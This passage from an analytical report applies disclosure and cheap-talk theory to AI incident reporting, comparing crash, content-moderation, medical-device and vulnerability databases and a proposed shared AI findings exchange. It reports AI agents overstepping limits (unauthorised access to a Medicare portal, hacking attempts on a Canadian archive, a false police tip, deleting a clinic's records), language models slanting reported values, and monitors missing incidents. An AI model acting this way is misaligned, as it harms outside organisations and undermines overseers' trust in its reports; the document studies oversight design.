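In the laboratory studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people convey less information as interests diverge, as the theory predicts, but they often convey more than the predicted amount. Language models exceed that amount by much more. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the role of the sender and told them the true value, the bias and the payoff rule. The models generally stated the true value plus their bias instead of naming a coarse band. At a bias of 0.12, the seven models that followed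 the required format conveyed about 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. The exaggeration gained them nothing, because a reader can subtract a constant.

Reasoning models could also play more strategically when prompted. When told how many bands the theory predicts, they gave a correct band in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. An AI agent that drafts incident reports might therefore slant them in a way that is easy to correct, unless its operator asks for a subtler slant. Real readers would have more trouble correcting for the bias, because the experiment stated it as a number and no incident report does.

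Reporting errors can even help the authority. Blume and colleagues worked through an example with a bias of 0.1 and an error in one message in 126. In incident terms, the erroneous messages all look like the gravest label. The authority then reads that label as 0.90 instead of 0.98, which makes developers with grave incidents more willing to use it. Three levels become possible, and the authority's mean squared error falls by about 3%. This gain is small and depends on the errors landing on the right label, so it doesn't justify careless forms.

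### Understood but not believed

A shared vocabulary lets a reader know exactly what a report means, but that doesn't make the report credible. FIPA's standard avoided this problem by requiring senders to be sincere. In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), Joseph Farrell considers players who share a language, so the literal meaning of even an unexpected message is clear and "only credibility restricts communication".

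Under Farrell's test, a claim is credible if the developers who would gain from being believed are exactly those for whom it is true. Suppose *b* is 0.3, so reports carry no information and the authority acts on 0.5 whatever it receives. A developer states that its incident was below 0.2. If the authority believed this, it would act on 0.1, which every developer with an incident below 0.6 would prefer to 0.5. The authority therefore has good reason not to believe the claim, however precisely the vocabulary defines 0.2.

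The claim that severity is below 0.73 passes the test, because only developers for whom it is true would gain from making it. But once the authority believes the claim, it will infer that any report without it describes an incident with severity above 0.73, so developers with worse incidents will start making the claim too. No stable pattern results, and Farrell showed that in some games no equilibrium passes the test.

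Lai and Lim (2018) tested the idea in the laboratory in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*. Players stuck to full honesty more often when no credible claim could upset it. The credibility of the available claims predicted how senders departed from honesty, and receivers' choices indicated that they understood the senders' incentives.

### When to read a blank as bad news

Suppose instead that a developer cannot lie. It has run a coding benchmark on its model, the score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the logs prove the result. The developer wants readers to think as well of the model as possible, and it can either publish the score or leave the field blank.

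If readers assume that a blank hides an average score of 0.5, every developer with a higher score will publish. The remaining blanks then average 0.25. Once readers realise this, every developer above 0.25 will publish, and so on until only developers that scored 0 leave blanks. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in 1981. It implies that readers should treat a blank as the worst news the developer could have. For example, they should take a blank field for the number of benchmark runs as a sign that there were many.

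The argument fails if readers cannot tell whether the filer has the information. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In his model, managers with bad news can stay silent because readers cannot tell them from managers who have no news.

Suppose readers know only that a developer has run the benchmark with probability *q*. Developers with scores below some cut-off will withhold them, and readers will average those scores with the unknown scores of developers that never ran the test. At the cut-off, a developer is indifferent between publishing and leaving the field blank, which gives

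```
cut-off = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))
```

| Chance that the developer has a score (*q*) | Scores withheld | Share of blanks that hide a score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.47 | 11% |
| 75% | Below 0.33 | 50% |
| 96% | Below 0.17 | 80% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | None above 0 | All |

Even if 99% of developers have run the test, about 9% of them can keep their scores hidden.

This model suits AI incidents because developers often don't know about their own failures. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two published cases, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. If a developer detected only a fifth of its incidents, its silence would usually mean it hadn't noticed one, and a regulator who assumed concealment would usually be wrong.

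A reader can infer almost nothing from some blank fields, such as a missing temperature setting in Every Eval Ever, because a developer would gain little by hiding it.

Forms can make a missing result less ambiguous by offering separate answers for "we did not test", "we tested and are withholding the result" and "we have no record". A developer could still falsely claim that it had not tested, so that answer is much more useful if someone could disprove it with server logs or invoices.

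### What readers do with silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory game in which senders disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and adjusted how much they withheld to match. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

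The unravelling stops early if readers are not sceptical enough. If they treat a blank as 0.4, every developer that scored less will leave the field blank. Those hidden scores average 0.2, so readers will overrate the models by 0.2 on average. A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. For AI reports, an authority could publish what its audits found behind blank fields, which would give readers the feedback that receivers in the experiment needed. Professional regulators may well be more sceptical than laboratory participants, but journalists and customers read these records too.

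### Where the models fit AI developers badly

| Model | What the filer can do | What the reader knows |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford and Sobel | Write anything, at no cost | The size of the filer's bias |
| Grossman and Milgrom | Withhold a fact but not misstate it | That the filer has the fact |
| Dye | Withhold a fact but not misstate it | Only how likely the filer is to have it |

All three models describe one filer, one reader and one report. AI developers' circumstances differ in at least four ways.

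A developer files many reports, and the authority may later learn how severe some of the incidents were. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Olszewski in which the sender also wants to seem honest. If that wish is strong enough, the only equilibrium is full honesty. They also cite work by Krishna and Morgan in which a two-way exchange before the final message can improve on the best one-shot report, which is a reason for the authority to ask follow-up questions. Reputation has less influence on a developer that expects few of its reports to be checked.

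Regulators, customers, rivals and courts may all read the same report. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, observe that research on disclosure has neglected the choice of audience. Suppose a developer's bias is 0.02 towards a safety regulator and 0.25 towards a court that might award damages. In separate confidential reports, it could credibly convey five levels to the regulator and nothing to the court. If both read one report and the developer cares equally about their reactions, the average bias of 0.135 applies and the report can convey two levels, so the court learns more than it would from a confidential report and the regulator much less. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping the details for trusted technical bodies.

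A legal penalty for the incident itself gives the developer a reason to understate it, which raises *b*. The workshop's participants suggested safe harbours from liability for those who report. A penalty for a false account instead gives the developer a reason to report accurately.

*Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models a sender whose cost of reporting depends on how far the report departs from an internal reference that only the sender sees, such as a company's own severity score. Even a small cost can make reports almost fully informative, though senders achieve this by distorting them more and more, and readers have to undo the distortion. Distortion can't keep growing on a form with a fixed lowest grade. According to Bertomeu, Kartik found that on a bounded scale, senders at one end reveal the truth and those at the other bunch together. If developers understate severity, they will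 therefore report grave incidents clearly, but the lowest grade will mix near misses with modest harm.

Bertomeu also finds that when interests are moderately misaligned, a label combined with a score tied to the internal reference conveys more than either alone. When interests are nearly aligned, labels alone are better because they can already be fine-grained. Adding the score shifts the boundaries between labels, which loses more information than the score supplies.

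A duty to report can also discourage developers from looking for problems. In Dye's model, a developer that can hide bad results loses nothing by running a test. If the law requires it to report whatever it becomes aware of, each new monitor may uncover something the developer has to file.

**Whistleblowers and other filers.** An employee, a customer or an outside researcher may report the same event. Lu (2017) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to several senders who may each observe the facts with slight errors. Consulting several senders does not produce full honesty, but choosing senders with small, opposite biases helps. The clinic that lost its records might overstate the harm about as much as Developer B understates it. A former employee in a dispute with the company may be too biased to be much use, unless they bring documents, which are evidence rather than cheap talk.

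In Dye's model, leaks can lead developers to withhold more scores. Suppose three-quarters of developers have a score, and half of all withheld scores leak. A smaller share of the remaining blanks then hide a score, so readers infer a higher score from a blank, and the cut-off below which developers withhold rises from 0.33 to 0.39. Leaks still reduce the share of known scores that stay hidden, from 33% to 19%. A penalty for withholding a score that later leaks would lower the cut-off.

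### Predictions that reporting data could contradict

Testing the models' predictions about real reports requires an independent measure of the facts, such as severity grades from people with no stake in the answer or benchmark scores from an outside rerun.

| Prediction | Finding that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Adding severity grades to a form does not make reports more informative | Filers' grades track independent grades more closely after the change |
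| Unreported incidents cluster just above the legal threshold | Auditors find as many far above it, relative to the number that occurred |
| Developers that face more liability use fewer grades | They use the scale as finely as developers with legal protection |
| Where the law punishes false accounts, reports are vaguest about mild incidents | They are equally vague about grave ones |
| Blanks hide worse results when the developer must have known the result | Audits find equally good results behind blank and completed fields |

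If the first prediction failed, that would be the most encouraging result for people who write standards, because it would suggest that vague definitions, rather than opposed interests, had been limiting what reports conveyed. If it held, the result would be harder to interpret, since inattentive filers might also ignore new grades. A better test would follow the same companies before and after a change in liability that did not change the reporting form. If their grades stayed just as informative, the cheap-talk model would be a poor guide to how AI developers report.

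## How companies have filled in mandatory standard forms

Mandatory reporting of AI incidents is too new to test those predictions, but companies in other industries have filed coded reports for years. Carmakers report crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), online platforms report content moderation decisions to the European Commission, and medical device makers report deaths and injuries to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Regulators, journalists and lawyers can use these records against the companies that filed them. Many of the records are vague or incomplete, and the reasons are usually much harder to establish.

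### Crash reports on automated driving

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 to named manufacturers and operators. The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, can do all the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible.

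NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, in effect since 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if the vehicle's driving automation system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and the crash had one of several listed outcomes. The company has five days to report if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an automated driving system (ADS), a towed vehicle also counts, and companies report less severe ADS crashes monthly. The deadline runs from when the company hears of an alleged crash, even if the allegation is unverified. A late, incomplete or false report can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

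Most of these triggers, such as whether an airbag deployed, need little judgement. A developer applying California's AI law, by contrast, may have to decide whether a model materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (2025) counted 137 data elements in the raw records up to July 2024. Many came in groups of three. For example, one column held the software version, another held a "Y" if the company did not know it, and a third held a "Y" if the company claimed it was confidential, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which defines the earlier form's fields. Readers could therefore distinguish an unknown version from one withheld as confidential, which a blank field alone would not allow.

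The table shows changes to the record of a July 2025 Tesla robotaxi crash in Austin, Texas. It combines details from Fortune (2026) and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

| Field | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2026 Model Y | Same |
| System engaged | ADS | Same |
| Crash with | SUV | Same |
| Speed | 2 mph | Same |
| Highest injury severity alleged | Property damage only | Minor injury with hospitalization |
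| Narrative | Redacted as confidential business information | The car was yielding in a right-turn lane and crept forward, and an SUV hit it from behind. The safety monitor later reported pain and sought medical evaluation. |

The coded fields do not make clear which vehicle hit the other. Before the narrative was made public, Fortune described a crash "into an SUV". The change in severity may well be innocent, since the monitor reported the pain only later and companies must update their reports when they learn something new. The date the monitor told Tesla would show whether the company updated its report on time.

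### What the 2025 amendment changed

NHTSA amended the order in 2025 to reduce the burden on companies. Some of the changes listed in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also affect what a reader can infer from the data.

| Earlier rule | Rule since June 2025 | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Report every month, even with nothing to report | Report monthly only after a reportable crash | Silence no longer amounts to a statement that there were no crashes |
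| Update reports at set intervals | Update only on receiving new information | An unchanged report may mean that nobody looked further |
| Every company involved reports the crash | One company reports unless another has different information | Fewer duplicates, but fewer second accounts |
| No damage threshold for minor ADS crashes | Damage must usually exceed $1,000 | Counts from before and after are not comparable |

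Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and this change matters most for honesty. Under the earlier rule, a company that hid a crash also had to file a false statement. Now it can simply file nothing, though NHTSA can still penalise the omission if it finds out. The change reduced paperwork, but one short yearly declaration could have kept most of the monthly report's benefit.

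### Redacted narratives

A company may claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. In the narrative, it must bracket the specific text it considers confidential. NHTSA still receives everything, and its chief counsel can reject the claim, but unless that happens the public sees only a notice of redaction.

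Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026) found that by July 2026 Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its 3,763 driver-assistance reports, along with the software version. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted essentially none of theirs. Without the software versions, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can use the records to separate Autopilot crashes from crashes involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance product.

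Tesla says it withholds the information because competitors could use it to assess Tesla's progress, which would harm the company financially. This is a plausible reason for hiding a software version, but a much weaker one for hiding every sentence about a crash, since other carmakers publish their crash descriptions and NHTSA asks companies to tailor their claims narrowly.

Under the theory of disclosure, readers should take the redactions as a sign of bad news. The robotaxi reports allow a small test, because Tesla redacted all 17 narratives and then released them in 2026. In six of the crashes, another road user hit a stationary Tesla, and in a seventh the Tesla was moving forward at 2 mph. In six others, the car touched an object such as a pole, a chain or a parked tow truck while the automated system was driving. In two more, a remote operator took over a stuck car and drove it into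 a fence or a barricade. On the whole, the narratives were milder than a suspicious reader would have guessed, and Electrek, a frequent critic of the redactions, wrote that they had hurt Tesla's reputation.

This is weak evidence about the thousands of driver-assistance narratives that remain secret, because some of those crashes were fatal and Tesla chose which set to release. NHTSA holds the full text, so it could settle the question by having independent reviewers grade a random sample of Tesla's narratives and a matching sample from other carmakers without knowing which company wrote them. If Tesla's were no more damaging, commercial confidentiality or habit would be the better explanation for the secrecy. A blanket policy also reveals less about Tesla's motives than a selective one, so the reviewers should check whether the few narratives that Tesla left open were unusually favourable.

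In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out that NHTSA appears to have the power to reject Tesla's confidentiality claims but does not use it. If rejection is unlikely, a company risks little by claiming everything as confidential.

### Unknown injuries and late reports

Most of Tesla's driver-assistance reports list the severity of injuries as "Unknown". NHTSA gives an innocent explanation that fits many of them. A car can automatically notify its maker that an airbag deployed, but not that the driver broke an arm. The company must file within days and pass on any new information it receives, but it has no duty to seek more. Companies therefore often do not know how severe the injuries were, and not knowing is convenient for them, as in Dye's model of managers who might have no news to disclose.

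The crash report form can help show whether Tesla marks severity "Unknown" because it lacks the information or because it is reluctant to disclose it. One field lists the data available on the crash, which can include video or a police report. If Tesla marked severity "Unknown" about as often when it held the police report as when it held only a signal from the car, lack of information would be a poor explanation. Researchers could do much of this comparison with the public files.

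Some reports also arrived late. In October 2025, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had identified numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. NHTSA could see the delays because each record includes the times of both the crash and the report. Nobody could make that check on an AI incident report that followed the OECD's form and omitted the optional date.

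NHTSA left open why the reports were late. It had preliminary information that faulty communication modules in the cars might have delayed some notices, so it asked for the date Tesla first learned of each crash, a history of system outages, and the steps employees took to find each one. These are the right data for telling outages from deliberate delay, because outages would delay reports of mild and serious crashes alike, whereas deliberate delay would probably affect mainly the embarrassing ones. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a fatal crash that the agency had read about in a newspaper, since a missing report leaves no trace in the data.

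The request also shows that Tesla had entered eight different sources of notice under the "other" option, including "Engineering Review" and "Internal Engineering Review", and "Employee Notification" and "Employee Verbal Notification". A program would count eight categories, though there may be only five or six, and NHTSA had to ask Tesla what they meant.

### The same field with different meanings

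Since first releasing the data in 2022, NHTSA has warned against using them to compare manufacturers' safety, partly because companies do not have to report how far their cars drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats the data as suitable for monitoring incidents but not for comparing systems. Better detection also raises the number of crashes a company reports. Tesla files roughly 85% of all driver-assistance reports, and it has more detailed remote data than a maker that hears of crashes only from customers. An AI developer that monitored its models closely would face the same unfair comparison.

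*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied which types of crash occurred, so it did not need mileage data. It reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 distinct ADS incidents and found several fields that companies fill in differently.

The most awkward field is the one for the type of driver. For a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None", while the former robotaxi company Cruise always entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)". In the 2021 to 2024 data, a program that counts only "None" as driverless finds 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's. Including "Remote" adds 120, all from companies other than Waymo. NHTSA defines "None" as no individual being responsible for any part of the driving, and "Remote" as covering a person elsewhere who can assist, so a car with a remote helper can fit either. Neither answer makes a crash look milder, so this ambiguity is very likely the whole reason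 the companies' answers differ.

Towing causes a subtler problem, because every company filled in the field truthfully and the results were still misleading. In 791 crashes, only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did, although the automated car was usually the one standing still. Jang attributes this to fleet operators collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. When the definition of a severe crash included any tow, reversing crashes appeared to make up 10.3 times the share that they do among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left.

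Jang also compared the narratives with the coded fields. At least 7.5% of narratives about crashes with injuries did not mention an injury, and at least 46.3% of those about crashes with police involvement did not mention the police. The writers may have seen no reason to repeat what they had already entered elsewhere. But the operators' wording had an effect. A language model that read only the narratives identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in 7 of the 26 crashes where the coded points of contact showed that it was. To test whether the omissions reflect brevity or slant, researchers could count how often narratives omit facts that favour the company, such as the other driver running a red light. Writers who were only being brief would omit those facts about as often as unfavourable ones.

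According to the senators' letter, Tesla's public statistics also use a narrower definition of a crash involving FSD than NHTSA's order does. Tesla counts a crash if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while the order uses 30 seconds. A crash in which the driver took over ten seconds before impact would therefore appear in the federal data but not in Tesla's. Evaluation results are similarly hard to compare when a developer reports a benchmark under its own settings.

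### What the crash records still made possible

Even the redacted reports contain the city, month, vehicle, road, speed and time of each crash. Electrek's reporters used these fields to match reports to fatal crashes in the local news, and by 15 October 2026 they had listed nine crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. In Lake Mary, Florida, a lorry hit a Model 3 that had stopped in a motorway lane, and troopers could not explain why it was there. Tesla's report showed that driver assistance was engaged and the speed was 0 mph. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches. Engagement does not prove that the system caused a crash, but without the standard fields nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA would have known to ask whether it did.

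NHTSA's own identifiers also work well. The agency adds a code that links reports on the same incident, and Jang found only five pairs that it had missed among 2,668 incidents. ETSI's record for AI incidents has no such field.

Researchers can use coded fields to answer questions that nobody had in mind when designing them. The form has no field for whether a robotaxi was carrying anyone, but the question about seat belts includes the answer "No Passenger In Vehicle". Jang used that answer to show that about 42% of the apparent gap in injuries between automated and human-driven cars existed because many of the automated cars were empty.

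Of the systems in this section, the Standing General Order most closely resembles reporting by AI developers, because the company filing the report built the system, controls the logs and may face a recall or a lawsuit. The main difference is that a car crash leaves wreckage, witnesses and often a police file. If an AI agent deletes a clinic's records, the only evidence may be in the logs of the developer and the clinic, so outsiders would have far less to compare with a redacted report.

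### Content moderation decisions in the EU

Under Article 24 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms must send the Commission a "statement of reasons" for each decision to restrict content. *Automated Transparency* (2024) describes the resulting database as new because it records individual decisions rather than yearly totals and receives them continuously. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) counts 35 attributes in a statement, of which some are compulsory, some are compulsory only in certain cases, and others are optional.

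The following invented record has the features that researchers most often criticise.

| Attribute | Entry |
|---|---|
| Platform (added by the database) | Platform P |
| Restriction | Video removed |
| Ground | Breach of the platform's terms |
| Category | A generic category for breaches of the terms |
| Content not considered illegal (optional) | Blank |
| Content language (optional) | Blank |
| Automated decision | Yes |

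The record is formally complete, but a reader cannot tell whether the video showed a scam, a threat or a copyrighted song. Of 25 real statements in *Record Sufficiency*, each from a different platform, 20 did not use the optional attribute to state that the content was legal. Some of those may have concerned content that the platform considered illegal.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit, found that only 3 of 16 very large platforms gave the language of the content. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, found that every platform filled in the compulsory attributes, but TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never used any of the optional ones. Platforms also relied heavily on a generic category, so making an attribute compulsory did not ensure that the entries were informative.

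*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), which reviews earlier studies, blames both the platforms and the form, because platforms report on themselves and can choose what to disclose, and the reporting tools let them comply with minimal detail.

The strongest evidence for an innocent explanation comes from *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), which used language models to map providers' terms and conditions to the Commission's categories. Subdivisions of the catch-all category overlapped with the specific categories, and the terms often seemed to cover different subjects from the Commission's list. An employee matching a platform's rule to a category could often have chosen any of several. The automatic labels agreed only modestly with those of the study's single human annotator, so the overlap in the published list is firmer evidence than the mapping. The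 study also examined rules rather than decisions, and could not estimate how much of the vagueness came from the form.

Cost is probably another large part of the explanation. A platform that files a statement for every decision has to automate the task, and the program that is cheapest to build assigns one category to each internal rule and skips the optional fields. Four platforms left every optional attribute empty, which fits this explanation, since selective concealment would more likely leave some filled in and others blank. Cost is a weaker explanation for omitting the language of posts. Large platforms must know the language of most posts to recommend them, and publishing it would let outsiders compare how thoroughly a platform moderates Danish and German.

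Researchers could test whether the Commission's list or the platforms are responsible for the vague reports by asking independent people to categorize a sample of removed posts using the list. If they also chose the catch-all category most of the time, the list would be at fault. If they usually agreed on a specific category, the platforms would be choosing to be vague, or at least not making the effort to be specific. The researchers would need to get the posts from the platforms because the database excludes personal data. Revising the list would provide another test, since platforms that had only been confused by the old categories should become more specific.

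These criticisms depended on comparable records, since nobody could have counted how many platforms omitted the language if each had published its own kind of report. But the database only loosely resembles AI incident reporting, because each statement describes a decision the platform stands by rather than a failure, and a single statement rarely matters. The database is more like a developer's log of blocked requests or banned accounts. Platforms' neglect of optional attributes has a closer parallel in AI evaluation reporting, where contributors to Every Eval Ever also left most optional settings blank.

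### Deaths under other codes

The FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database contains reports on suspected problems with medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file these reports, and doctors and patients can file them voluntarily. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* describes the main fields: the device, the manufacturer, the dates, an event type, a description of the event and the manufacturer's comments. The event type is "death", "injury", "malfunction" or "other".

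Here is one report on a blood glucose monitor, from *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Device | Dario Blood Glucose Monitoring System |
| Manufacturer | DarioHealth |
| Date | 30 November 2018 |
| Event type | Death |
| Description | A user's wife called to report his death, and later clarified that it had nothing to do with the device |

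One study of reports on devices that use machine learning found that 91% had the code "malfunction" and only two, or 0.21%, had the code "death". Both of those described deaths unrelated to the device. The "death" code appears to be wrong for them, because the FDA reserves it for cases in which the reporter believes the device caused or may have caused the death.

Errors in the other direction are more worrying. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites an analysis that found that nearly a quarter of device-related deaths in MAUDE were filed under "injury", "malfunction" or "other". It also gives a total of about 83,000 death-associated reports from 2008 to 2017. If those were only three-quarters of the true number, about 28,000 more would be under other codes, and a search for "death" would miss them. These are counts of reports, and several reports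 can describe one death.

Much of the miscoding could be honest, because the choice of code depends on an opinion about cause and the definitions leave room for doubt. *Device-related patient outcomes for coronary stents* describes "death" as also covering cases in which the clinical cause is unknown. If a faulty pump is found beside a patient who was already dying, one hospital could choose "malfunction" and another "death". *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents* (2026) adds that records with the death code differ greatly in the strength of their evidence, and that MAUDE contains incomplete and sometimes contradictory reports.

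Manufacturers also have a reason to prefer "malfunction". An estimate of the total cannot show whether they act on it, because hospitals and patients file reports too. The most useful test would compare manufacturer and hospital reports on the same deaths. If both used milder codes at the same rate, the definitions would be the likely cause, but motive would be the better explanation if manufacturers used them much more often, especially for devices already involved in lawsuits. Hospitals are not perfectly neutral, since a device failure can draw attention away from a surgeon's mistake.

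Readers can detect the miscoding because each record has both a code and a description. The crash reports also need both, because their codes record injuries that the narratives leave out. If a form for AI incidents had only a severity grade or only free text, readers could not check one against the other.

Missing reports are probably a much larger problem than wrong codes. The study of the European regulation cites an Australian estimate that about 0.5% of adverse device events reach the authorities, though deaths are reported more often than milder events. Aviation tries to reduce underreporting with a confidential reporting system.

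MAUDE most resembles AI incident reporting in its disputes over cause. Deciding whether a device contributed to a sick patient's death is like deciding whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, or whether the model or the agent caused the loss of the clinic's records. MAUDE also accepts reports from several parties, as an AI authority could by inviting both the clinic and the developers to file. But a physical device has a product code and a patient has a medical record, while an AI model can change without the user noticing.

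### Vulnerability scores

Software security is a rare case in which two parties score the same flaw on the same scale. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software vendors, give each publicly known flaw an identifier and often a severity score. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has also scored many of the same flaws. Both use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, in which the scorer answers fixed questions, such as how difficult an attack would be and whether it requires a user to do something.

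*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared the scores of 288 such organisations with the NVD's. In a pairwise comparison, 73% of the organisations differed from the NVD on at least one answer for most of the flaws they had rated. On a second measure, based on the view of people who use the scores, the figure was 48%. The disagreements were most often about how difficult the attack was, whether it needed a user's involvement, and its impact.

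Vendors, researchers and emergency response teams diverged more often than other groups. Vendors may want their products to look safer, but researchers and response teams generally have no product to protect. The NVD tended to trust the scores of all three groups. Differences in knowledge can explain much of the divergence. For example, a vendor may know that a flaw works only in an unusual configuration that the public description does not mention. The study found a positive trend after 2025 and suggests that more detailed descriptions may reduce disagreement.

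Some disagreement is not deliberate. The researchers also grouped flaws with identical descriptions and checked whether the flaws in each group received consistent answers. Any inconsistency within a group sets a minimum level of noise, and a gap between scores would have to exceed it to suggest deliberate understatement. As with incident labels, the test for understatement is whether a vendor's scores for its own products fall below the NVD's more often than a disinterested researcher's scores do.

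This system is the closest match for evaluation results, where a developer and an independent evaluator can test the same model on the same benchmark. Vulnerability scores depend more on judgement than benchmark scores do, because the difficulty of an attack can't be computed by counting correct answers. But a second score has been much easier to find for a vulnerability. The NVD routinely scored flaws that vendors had already scored, although NIST, which runs it, announced in April 2026 that this would end. In the Evaluation Cards audit, nearly every score had only one reporter.

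## Confidential exchanges, preserved evidence and outside checks

Because most AI benchmark scores have only one reporter, and for many incidents the developer's account is the only one, a developer that misuses a shared term can expect that nobody will contradict it. Misuse pays if

```
gain from misuse  >  chance of discovery × penalty
```

Suppose Developer B would gain $1 million by falsely reporting an incident as a near miss. If outsiders discover one false label in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to make the lie unprofitable, but if they discover half, it only has to exceed $2 million. Preserved records and outside checks make discovery more likely, and protecting companies that admit mistakes reduces what they gain by hiding them.

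### Aviation's confidential reports

The usual model for protecting filers is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has taken reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a newsletter article, explains the design. Pilots report to NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees the report, and the pilot receives proof of filing. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA waives the fine.

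The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. A separate independent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents in the United States, so aviation doesn't depend on confidential reports to learn about its worst events.

According to TinyFish, the system has received more than a million reports and has never exposed a reporter's identity. But voluntary reports don't reliably show how common a mistake is. If reports of pilots lining up with the wrong runway rose from 200 a year to 400, pilots could be making the mistake twice as often or reporting it twice as often. The waiver probably affects which mistakes they report, since it is most useful to a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed. Once NASA has removed the pilot's name, nobody can go back and check the account.

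AI developers would be harder to protect than pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but very few companies could have run the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so readers of a report on that breach could tell who filed it even with the name removed. To hide the company, an exchange would also have to remove the model and its version, but developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need those details to fix a flaw.

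### SAFE and its triggers

In late July 2026, a group of technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to share open-source security tools for AI. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the alliance's draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the first version. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly, and recommend fixes. Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano said SAFE was modelled on NASA's system (Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*).

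According to Axios, members would have to report when an AI system accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission to. They would also have to report certain near misses. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a developer whose agent attacked a real company because it mistook the company for a simulation would still have to report the attack.

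Most of these conditions concern who accessed what, so the filer doesn't have to grade the harm. They resemble NHTSA's rule about airbags more than California's test of catastrophic risk. The exception is the operator's suspicion, which others can't observe directly, like the beliefs in FIPA's definition of `inform`.

Three recent events and the invented clinic show how far the conditions apply. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, including some that were not public (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*). The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the other two events. Agents made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned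 to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

| Event | Would a SAFE member have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Yes, as unauthorised access |
| Canadian archive | Perhaps, as a near miss |
| False police tip | Probably not, since the agent filled in a public form |
| Clinic's deleted records | Probably not, since the agent had permission to delete |

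SAFE would therefore be better at covering agents that break in than agents that misuse access they were given. This suits an alliance concerned with security, but it leaves out accidents like the clinic's, which two developers are most likely to disagree about.

Near misses may be the most useful events to share. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that breaches make headlines but nobody hears of an agent that probes a boundary and fails. Near misses are also the easiest events to hide, because there is no victim who could file a second report.

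### SAFE's deadlines and records

The table combines the deadlines reported by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisation |
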